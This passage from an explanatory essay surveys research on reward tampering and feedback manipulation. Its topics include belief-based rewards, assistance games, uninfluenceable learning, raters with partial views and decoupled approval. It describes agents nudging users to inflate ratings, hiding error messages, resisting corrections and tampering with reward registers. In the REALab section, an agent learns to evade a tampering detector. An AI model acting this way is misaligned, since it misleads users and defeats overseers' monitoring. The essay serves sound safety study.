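One response is to let the reward function use the agent's whole history of actions and observations, instead of only the latest observation. A reward function based only on a calendar entry can't distinguish a real meeting from a fake one. With the full history, it could detect that the assistant created the entry and that the other person never replied.

Everitt and colleagues prove that whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that the agent gains nothing from changing. This function gives reward for as long as the agent acts that way. In their gridworld, it would give reward only if the agent moved up, then right, then stopped. They acknowledge that this is hardly practical, because a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly. A useful function would have to recognise success however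 the agent achieved it, which is harder when the agent can influence the evidence.

History-based rewards also don't prevent the agent from replacing its reward function. The old function could penalise the agent for this only if it were still in use afterwards, so history-based rewards need to be combined with a method such as current-reward-function optimisation.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent believes

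Hibbard's solution is to base reward on the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns this model from its own actions and observations. The reward function then uses the relevant part of the model, such as whether a particular person is healthy. An assistant that had put a fake meeting in the calendar would still believe that no meeting had been arranged, so it would get no reward for the entry.

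In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable in the environment is either true or false and takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action correctly guessed the variable's current value. It can observe the variable or overwrite its observation with any value.

Hibbard's reward compares the agent's guess with the value in the agent's model. If it compared the guess with the observation instead, the agent could overwrite the observation to match and earn 1 every time. An agent that keeps watching can be sure of three values out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it constantly overwrites what it sees, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

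This reason depends on the world being partly unpredictable because, as Hibbard notes, an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world would no longer need to observe anything. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, in terms that will later match something in that model. If the goal is that "John Smith" should be healthy, the agent has to work out which part of its model represents John Smith and what counts as his health, and it may find no match. Hibbard shows that the method works in his two examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

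Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the numbers (0.9, 0.1) mean that the agent is 90% sure a task is finished. After an update to its model, the same belief might appear as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. This again creates time-inconsistency, and the agent can either plan for the change or ignore it. An agent that plans for the change may try to preserve its predictive model, even if the update would make it more accurate.

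The agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, because its beliefs can't contain information it never received. The reward function can encourage the agent to get this information by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete. For a personal assistant, this might mean giving reward for a booking only after the airline confirms it. But many of an assistant's effects, such as whether its advice was good for the user, may never become that clear.

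Everitt and colleagues show that these designs can be combined in one agent that uses belief-based rewards, scores the future with its current reward function, and ignores later changes to both that function and its model. Under their assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward. They present these as design principles and leave turning them into practical algorithms to later work.

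### An implementation

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the principle into a working training method. They write that earlier papers on the idea had not evaluated it in practice. Their agent begins with a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. From these it learns a reward model and a value function, which estimates long-run reward. It then checks each new experience before learning from it:

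1. The agent compares the reward it received with the one its reward model predicted. If the two are close, it stores the experience as usual.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself and trains them for the same number of steps. One copy trains with the new experience and the other without it.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave, and scores both using its current reward model and value function.
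4. It stores the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

Suppose an assistant does one-day jobs, and its reward model values help at 6 and a nudge at 2. It sends a nudge by chance and receives a rating of 7. It then compares two copies of itself, one that learns from this rating and starts to nudge, and one that ignores it and continues to help. The current reward model scores the first copy at 2 and the second at 6, so the assistant discards the rating and never learns that nudging leads to high ratings.

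Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots. In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, a switch raised the observed reward for a rock to 10. A simulated robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding still in a small area for 15 steps. Standard agents learned to exploit these flaws. Agents using the new method performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained directly on the true reward.

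The checks have to look more than one training step ahead. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single step, they could not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time its behaviour had changed, its reward model and value function already favoured the hack. On the simulated robots, the full method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, even though it checked only surprising rewards.

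A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from every experience, using the frozen model's scores. This is the simplest form of current-reward-function optimisation. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the elaborate checks were often unnecessary. In one of the other two, the agent loses reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. With a frozen model, nine of ten runs on this task performed worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, whereas the full method still worked. Freezing also failed badly in one run with a four-legged robot, because the agent exploited errors in the frozen model.

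The remaining task tests input tampering. The agent has to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes them all look watered. The full method worked on this task only because the researchers supplied a model of the tomatoes' real condition and used it to judge the agent's plans. Hibbard's agent would have to learn such a model itself.

The method depends heavily on its starting data, and without initial training it did no better than a standard agent. Adding more supervisors to one of the gridworlds, which changed only its appearance, made detection less consistent. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true return, storing an experience can lower the forecast policy's true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, though they note that a small ε is not guaranteed. The proof covers one experience at a time, so small losses could still add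 up.

The method compares the agent's future with and without a change, so the agent behaves much like one that plans for changes to its reward function. This could be a problem when the new feedback is right. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its highest score for archiving messages unanswered, and the user begins to rate this badly. A copy that learned from the bad ratings would archive less, so the current model would score it lower. The assistant would discard the ratings that could correct it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences.

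### Applying the designs to a language-model assistant

All these agents can predict future states and score them with a reward function. A language-model assistant trained on ratings may lack these abilities. Its developers use a reward model during training, but the assistant doesn't necessarily use one when it acts. That reward model usually scores written answers, so it can't be applied directly to a prediction about the user's finances next month. A developer would have to build a way to predict such effects and a function to judge them. Even then, training the assistant towards this objective might produce a system that pursues something else, a problem Everitt and colleagues set aside.

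Developers can apply part of the principle from outside by keeping the reward model fixed while they train the assistant, so that no answer can change how the model scores later ones. This protection ends when they update the reward model on new ratings. In the ratings example, the updated model would favour the nudge.

For a coding agent, the equivalent is to score its work with clean copies of the original tests, as OWE-Bench does. This prevents training from reinforcing tampering, but it doesn't immediately remove a habit the model learned elsewhere.

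The assumption of privacy is also doubtful for an assistant. Developers study its answers and written reasoning for signs of what it is pursuing, and may retrain or withdraw it based on what they find. If the assistant had a reward function, the function's contents could therefore affect how people treated the assistant, separately from what it did for its user. Even an assistant that ignored future changes to its behaviour could have a reason to alter the function, or at least to make it look different.

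A fixed function can also be wrong from the start, like the reward model in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues that favoured answers mentioning "AI". An assistant that used that model to score possible futures would have no reason to tamper with it, and would keep mentioning "AI" until somebody noticed the error and corrected the model. The assistant might resist the correction if it planned for changes to its reward function, whereas if it ignored such changes, it would accept the correction but have no reason to ask for one.

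An assistant that ignores future changes to its reward function can serve the user badly even when the user announces a change in advance. Suppose a user who has always preferred trains says on Thursday that they may switch to flights on Friday. An assistant that plans only by Thursday's reward function could buy a non-refundable train ticket that evening. It would see value in waiting only if it treated its current reward function as incomplete evidence of what the user wants.

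## Can an assistant treat feedback as evidence of what the user wants?

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to wait before buying a non-refundable train ticket. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want a train or a flight on Friday, and that the right ticket is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. Buying the train ticket on Thursday is worth 0.5 on average. Waiting a day and asking is worth 0.9, if the delay makes the user worse off by 0.1.

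Assistance games build this uncertainty into the assistant's objective. In these models, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Alan Fern and colleagues had described a similar model in 2014. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set out the game roughly as follows:

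1. Chance determines the starting state and a parameter θ, which stands for what the user wants. The user knows θ and the assistant does not.
2. At each step, the user and the assistant each take an action.
3. Both earn the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The world then moves to its next state.
4. The assistant chooses its next action from the record of states and actions so far.

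The assistant's objective is the expected total of R. A rating is just one of the user's actions, so a high one earns the assistant nothing by itself. It only changes what the assistant believes about θ, through Bayes' rule:

P(θ | rating) ∝ P(rating | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the probability the assistant assigned, before seeing the rating, to θ being what the user wants. P(rating | θ), the likelihood, is how probable this rating would be if the user wanted θ.

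In the ratings example, if the assistant knows that the first nudge adds 5 to every rating, it treats an 11 from a nudged user as a 6. Nudging therefore gains nothing under the assistant's own objective, so the assistant helps every day.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this approach direct learning. The feedback matters only for the assistant's later decisions, as with the question about trains or planes, so the assistant has no reason to slant it. Direct learning requires the feedback to meet the assumptions that current-reward-function optimisation makes about the reward function. For example, feedback must not change the world directly, as a public review would if it changed a restaurant's prices. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible.

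### Learning that the assistant cannot steer

An assistant can also learn a reward function without calculating likelihoods, for instance by adopting whatever goal the user states. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when such an assistant can choose what it learns. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability, based on the complete history of the assistant's actions and observations.

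A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts outside the assistant's control, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment, then

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

where the sum runs over all the environments. A weaker property, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable, requires only that the assistant can't change the average reward function it expects to learn, whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

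In the paper's example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Bankers succeed more easily, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child learns anything depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes beforehand | What the choice of parent changes | Learning process |
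|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | nothing | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | the answer, when they disagree, but not the odds | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | the career | riggable |

If a child asks a parent which career to pursue and both parents would give the same answer, the child learns that answer whichever parent they ask. But if the child knows how the parents disagree, they can choose their career by choosing which parent to ask.

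The child's influence is less obvious when the parents' answers are independent, because the child has even odds of each career whichever parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that it still has influence by considering the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right. That child could be in this world, so banking would have to be right in it. By the same reasoning about a child who asks the father, medicine would have to be right in it too, but no fact about the world can make both careers the right one.

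Their chess example shows why such influence matters. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play. On heads it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, and it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win, so the best policy is to swap.

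Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart's reward functions can be strange. In the example of the child with independent parents, if both would say banker, the reward function is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. The theorem also covers the chess agent, so an uninfluenceable process can still teach an agent to lose. Uninfluenceability concerns how the agent arrives at its reward function, so a designer has to check separately that the function is sensible.

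### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead to behaviour that is bad by every reward function the agent might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and that asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. The child asks the mother, because that leads to a reward of 9 (10 − 1), while asking the father leads to a reward of 1. Yet asking the father is 1 point better under both reward functions, scoring 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. The child gives up that point to hear the answer that leads to a higher reward.

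Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a loss. With any riggable process, the agent will accept one under some relabelling of the rewards, which keeps the learning rule but attaches different reward functions to its answers. An assistant with a riggable process might therefore behave well with one set of possible goals and badly with another. For example, if it adopts whatever goal its user states, it could waste an hour of the user's time talking them into an easier request.

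### What the user would have said

Armstrong and colleagues use a thought experiment about an envelope to show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent that has to maximise the reward function someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't affect its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. But suppose the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so.

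More generally, the designer chooses a fixed safe policy, such as asking the user a neutral question and then waiting. The agent optimises the reward function that it would have learned by following that policy. For each environment μ,

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | safe policy, μ) × P(R | h)

where the sum runs over the complete histories h. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing the agent does can change the result.

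The researchers tested this idea in a gridworld version of the career example. The money is one square north of the agent's starting position, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. A standard agent weights the two reward functions equally until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to walk east to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The researchers also used what she would say as the true reward. They trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

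| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | takes the money: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | takes the money without asking: expects 4.9, true reward −0.1 | takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | asks the father, who is closer: expects 5.2, true reward 2.45 | asks the mother: 5.0 |
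| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | asks the father: 5.2 | asks the father: 5.2 |

The standard agent wastes steps asking a question when it already knows the answer will suit it. When both parents would say doctor, it avoids asking, because it values the money at 5 (half of 10) until somebody answers. A personal assistant that learned this way could have a reason to avoid asking a question because it could predict the answer.

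A counterfactual agent has to predict feedback that nobody gave in order to compute its objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can learn to do this if the causal mechanisms that produce feedback work the same way in the actual world and under the safe policy. In the ratings example, the assistant could compare users who received a nudge with users who did not, and work out what a nudged user would otherwise have said. Somebody also has to choose the safe policy and define its terms. Armstrong and colleagues note that even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent".

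A counterfactual assistant may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to book nothing, and the assistant's bookings flood the user's phone with reminders. The user complains, but the assistant ignores the complaint because there would have been no reminders under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the assistant should also ignore possible changes to its learning process when it plans, so that the user can replace that process if it causes problems.

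### How the assistant knows what a rating means

The assistant that read an 11 as a 6 already knew that a nudge adds 5 to every rating. Suppose instead that it assigns probability q to this explanation, and otherwise believes that the nudge really improves the user's days by as much as the ratings suggest. Nudging once and then helping is worth 56 if the nudge only inflates ratings and 106 if the improvement is real, for an average of 106 − 50q. Helping every day is worth 60 in both cases, so the assistant nudges if q is below 0.92. Even when it is 90% sure that the nudge would only inflate its ratings, it nudges because it expects 61 from doing so, compared with 60 from helping every day.

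More ratings would not help, because both explanations predict the same ratings. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that the assistant never observes the true reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from data within the model, and the designer has to supply it. If the designer leaves out the effect of nudges, q is 0 and the assistant has the same incentive as one that maximises its ratings, while being convinced that it is serving the user.

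Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving the likelihood from the assumption that users are Boltzmann-rational. Such a user chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they usually pick the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. A larger β means fewer mistakes. But feedback from a user whom the assistant has manipulated need not follow this rule. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the assistant also cannot learn both how users behave and what they value at the same time without further assumptions. For example, a user who always gives low ratings in the evening might dislike what the assistant does then, or might be tired.

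A wrong likelihood can also lead the assistant to dismiss feedback it should accept. If it assumes complaints made in the evening reflect only tiredness, it will learn nothing from them.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which the user can't correct the assistant at all. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot must work out which of two shapes the person wants. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next. The other needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, choosing at random between equally good moves.

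Under this assumption, someone who wants the first shape always places the next block at the side, and someone who wants the other does so half the time. If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability of b, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b). Suppose the person wants the first shape and b is 0.25. A block at the side raises the probability to only 0.4, so the robot continues with the wrong shape. A block on top would make the robot certain that the person wants the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, neither move stops the robot from building the wrong shape.

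The robot can fix this by assuming that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then start with the block on top, so a block at the side clearly indicates the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this assumption resolves the robot's uncertainty in one step for a special class of games. Earlier researchers had objected that such robots may be more sensitive to errors in their model of the user, since the user might not be trying to inform them. The reply is that these robots respond more to what people do, even if the model is inaccurate, and so leave people with more control.

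Other models exclude this difficulty by assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from an assistance game in which the user's judgements contain random noise whose distribution both the user and the assistant know.

With the counterfactual approach, the assistant needs to know only how a user who had never received a nudge would judge the two plans, which it can estimate from other users. It doesn't have to decide whether a nudge inflates ratings or improves the user's life. The drawback is that it holds the user to the judgement they would have made without the nudge, even if the nudge was good for them, for example because it introduced them to music they came to love.

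### How much the assistant should ask

A direct learner may have a reason to influence its user in order to get more information. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to find out what they prefer. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't rule this out, because interrogation can speed up learning without pushing it in any particular direction.

One answer is to include a penalty for asking questions in the shared reward. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model assistants, with a reward equal to the value of reaching the user's goal minus a penalty for the actions the user and the assistant take along the way. A question is then worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than the penalty for asking. The assistant's internal model of the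 user differs from the simulated user it talks to, which is a fairer test than giving it a perfect model. The designer still has to set the penalty correctly, because interrogating the user could look worthwhile if the penalty for their discomfort is too low.

The opposite problem appears as the assistant becomes more certain. In the train example, asking is worth 0.9, so an assistant that is 95% sure the user wants a train buys the ticket without asking. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but if its belief is wrong, it may miss the information that would correct it.

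*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a forum post, describes both problems for assistants that serve different people. One assistant might poison another assistant's user so that the user gives no feedback. The post proposes having each assistant assume that all people want similar things, so that it would gain more by observing the other user than by interfering. The author concedes that an assistant might then interrogate that user as an "information pump". A commenter adds that this protection is temporary because the assistant could return to manipulation once it had learned enough.

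### When the user sees only part of what happened

Assistants do much of their work where users can't see it, for instance on web pages the user never opens. Lang and colleagues analyse what ordinary RLHF learns under these conditions. They model a rater who sees only some observations o, forms a belief B(s′ | o) about the events that led to them, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. If training treats these preferences as though the rater had seen everything, the assistant's score for a sequence of events s is

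G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

where G is the true total reward, o is what the rater sees when s happens, and the sum runs over the possible sequences s′. The assistant earns its score by making events look good.

In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a rater who sees no error thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded. The rater then gives a failed installation 0 if the error is visible and 0.8 if the assistant hides it.

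Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises G_obs but not the true reward must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways. It may make raters overestimate its performance more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may give up some true reward to make a better impression, which they call overjustification. An assistant that clutters its output with very detailed logs could be an example of overjustification.

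A learning algorithm that takes the rater's beliefs into account does better, but may still not learn enough. Suppose comparisons with other logs show that the rater values a log without errors at 0.8. Correctly interpreted, this means only that

0.8 × G(success) + 0.2 × G(hidden failure) = 0.8

Values of 1 for success and 0 for a hidden failure fit this equation, but so do 0.75 and 1, which would make the hidden failure the better outcome. Other comparisons resolve this ambiguity in some settings, but Lang and colleagues show that where it remains, it can allow arbitrarily high regret.

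They assume that the algorithm knows the rater's beliefs, and that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. The second assumption excludes cases such as an assistant that manages a user's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on their result with a broader model, in which what the rater sees can also depend on the agent's actions.

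An assistant in an assistance game can have a reason to reveal errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an installation succeeds half the time and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches logging on.

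But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant that fully shares the user's goals may sometimes have to hide information. They identify three reasons:

- The assistant knows something it has no way to say. A user is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's system. It removes the others from the list. This reason disappears if the assistant can simply tell the user.
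- The assistant needs to learn a preference. A user's choice between two similar computers reveals little, so the assistant makes one of them look like a different type to find out which type the user prefers. If each can communicate freely with the other, the assistant has no need to do this.
- The user makes mistakes. A manual gives the exact values of two command options, and a summary says only which is better. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. If the user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they earn 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they make more mistakes when the options look close in value.

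The disguised computer comes close to the deception that assistance games were meant to prevent, even though the assistant does it for the user's benefit. Emmons and colleagues doubt that a communication channel would always solve the problem in practice, since explanations take time and people may misunderstand them. In their simulation of a choice between five products, hiding products always lowered the payoff if the assistant had no private information. The more private information it had, the more it gained from hiding some products. An investigator who catches an assistant hiding something therefore can't conclude from this alone that it is trying to improve its ratings.

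### Building an assistant this way

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a Minecraft-like game without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player had in mind.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could give it a reason to stop the player from building. In their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the player's goal and next moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

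With a simulated player, the new assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. The new assistant also reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert scored 1.7 and the expert scored 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke others that were wrong for the same reason.

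The assistant needed a good model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models and found that those based on near-optimal play predicted real people badly and built much faster than people did. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of real players, learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people.

The experiment shows that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but it provides little evidence about manipulation. During training, a program calculated the reward by comparing the building with the player's actual goal, so the assistant had no ratings to inflate. The assistant also couldn't change which house the player wanted.

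For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose having one model play a user with a written task, while a second model judges whether the assistant has completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge, which is given the task. But the judge's score would be the observed reward, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors, as coding agents have exploited flaws in automatic tests.

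*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. The guarantee compares their total reward over T rounds with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. Any shortfall from that benchmark grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, although halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

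The guarantee requires that the user also follow a particular algorithm and that the assistant see the true reward after every round. A personal assistant can't see that reward. The guarantee allows the user's preferences to change from round to round, but only if nothing that happens in the game affects how they change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant changed what its user wanted.

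## Does it help to reward approved actions instead of outcomes?

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Before each step, such an agent estimates how highly its supervisor would rate each option after thinking it over carefully, then takes the option with the highest estimate. If a user would approve of waiting before buying a non-refundable train ticket, the assistant waits, without needing a theory of what the user ultimately wants.

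Approval here means a supervisor's judgement of a proposed action, taking into account its expected long-run consequences. It differs from a satisfaction rating, which records how the user feels after the assistant has acted. Because the supervisor has already considered the long-run consequences, the training can be myopic, meaning that it reinforces each action using only that action's immediate score.

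Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* considers an agent that could take its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. This is an extreme version of the interrogation problem in assistance games. An approval-directed agent would avoid doing this as long as it predicted that the user would object.

The assistant can still influence the approval itself. If the user scores each message after reading it, a nudge earns 7 and helping earns 6, so a myopic assistant sends the nudge.

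### Asking about one action and taking another

One way to prevent this would be for the assistant to describe each action to its supervisor and wait for a score before acting. A message can't flatter someone who scored it before receiving it. But a person would have to be available at every step, which is impractical for an assistant that takes hundreds of steps an hour. Uesato and colleagues get similar protection without the wait by using decoupled feedback, which is feedback about an action other than the one actually taken. Their method, decoupled approval, works like this:

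1. The assistant observes the current state, s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy. Independently, it draws a second action k from the same policy, to use as a query.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to a new state, s′.
4. The supervisor scores k as something the assistant could have done in s. The score arrives with whatever corruption s′ produces.
5. Training makes k more or less likely according to this score. The action a gets neither credit nor blame.

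In the ratings example, the assistant might nudge the user and ask about helping, or help the user and ask about nudging. If each job lasts one day, these are the possible scores:

| Action taken | Score for a query about helping | Score for a query about nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 6 | 2 |
| Nudge | 11 | 7 |

If the user's mood adds c points to the score, a query about helping scores 6 + c and a query about nudging scores 2 + c, so helping scores 4 points higher whichever action the assistant takes. In ordinary training, the assistant sees only the 6 for helping and the 7 for nudging, so nudging scores 1 point higher.

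### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes that in any given state, corruption adds the same amount to the answer to every query. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of k, and c(s′) the amount added. The policy-gradient update is the score times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. Apart from the learning rate, its expected value is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

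The corruption depends on a, through s′, but k is independent of a. This is why the last term splits into a product of two averages. The second of these averages is zero, because the probabilities of all the possible queries always add up to 1:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

What remains is the update the assistant would have received from uncorrupted approval.

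For the one-day assistant that nudges with probability p, the average corruption is 5p, and the expected change in its single parameter is

α × p(1 − p) × [(2 + 5p) − (6 + 5p)] = −4α × p(1 − p)

Under ordinary training, the last factor was 7 − 6, which made nudges more common. With decoupled approval it is −4, as it would be if the algorithm had access to the true reward. Uesato and colleagues prove that the update incentives are aligned for policies that mix two fixed strategies, and that a version based on Q-learning converges to the policy the supervisor most approves of.

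The corruption cancels only on average. After a nudge, a query about nudging scores 7, and the basic algorithm reinforces nudging because any positive score makes the queried action more likely. Helping becomes more likely than nudging over many queries, and larger corruption makes this process noisier.

Rewarding approved actions only requires the supervisor to think that helping is better than nudging, even if they don't recognise the nudge as manipulation. This is a considerable advantage over penalising manipulation, which works only when somebody can detect it.

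### A reward made of movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, the 3D world of apples and movable blocks mentioned earlier, so that all feedback passes through registers, which are physical objects that store numbers. A register is usually a pair of blocks, and the number it stores is the distance between them along one axis. A program writes the feedback by positioning one of the blocks, and the agent reads the distance. The agent can also push, carry or throw either block.

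If the agent moves the offset block, it falsifies one reading, because the program puts the block back at the next step. For a personal assistant, this is like getting a user to misreport their satisfaction once. If the agent moves the base block instead, every later reading is wrong too, which is like permanently changing the user's preferences, as the nudge does.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

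Uesato and colleagues trained several agents on this task. The standard agent received the true reward through a register. For the approval agents, the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. It scored each action by its estimated long-run value compared with the other available actions, and was not designed to discourage tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback written and the feedback read ever differed by more than 10.

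| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to touch the registers, so its 6% rate probably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. A lower rate was unlikely, because the method stops reinforcing tampering but doesn't teach the agent to avoid it.

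Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from myopic training on approval, even without decoupling. The comparison favors approval a little, since the supervisor already knew how to do the task and gave the agent much more information at each step than a count of apples would. Uesato and colleagues also warn that myopia may be enough in some tasks and not in others. It works well if the agent doesn't come across opportunities to tamper on its way to the apples, but an assistant that reports to its user all day has such an opportunity at every step.

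The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It ended the episode whenever it estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%, and otherwise reduced the reward in proportion to that probability. When the researchers tested it on a standard agent that it hadn't been trained on, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A developer relying on the detector's alarms would have thought that training had removed much more of the tampering than it had.

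Each result averages only two training runs, although the runs mostly agreed closely. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could score. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the method may not need that much feedback. But nobody in this experiment had to judge a hypothetical action, which is harder than judging one they have just seen.

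### How the corruption can get back in

The Q-learning version keeps a running estimate of the supervisor's approval for each action and updates only the estimate for the action it queries. Uesato and colleagues found that this algorithm can still learn to tamper if it lacks one correction.

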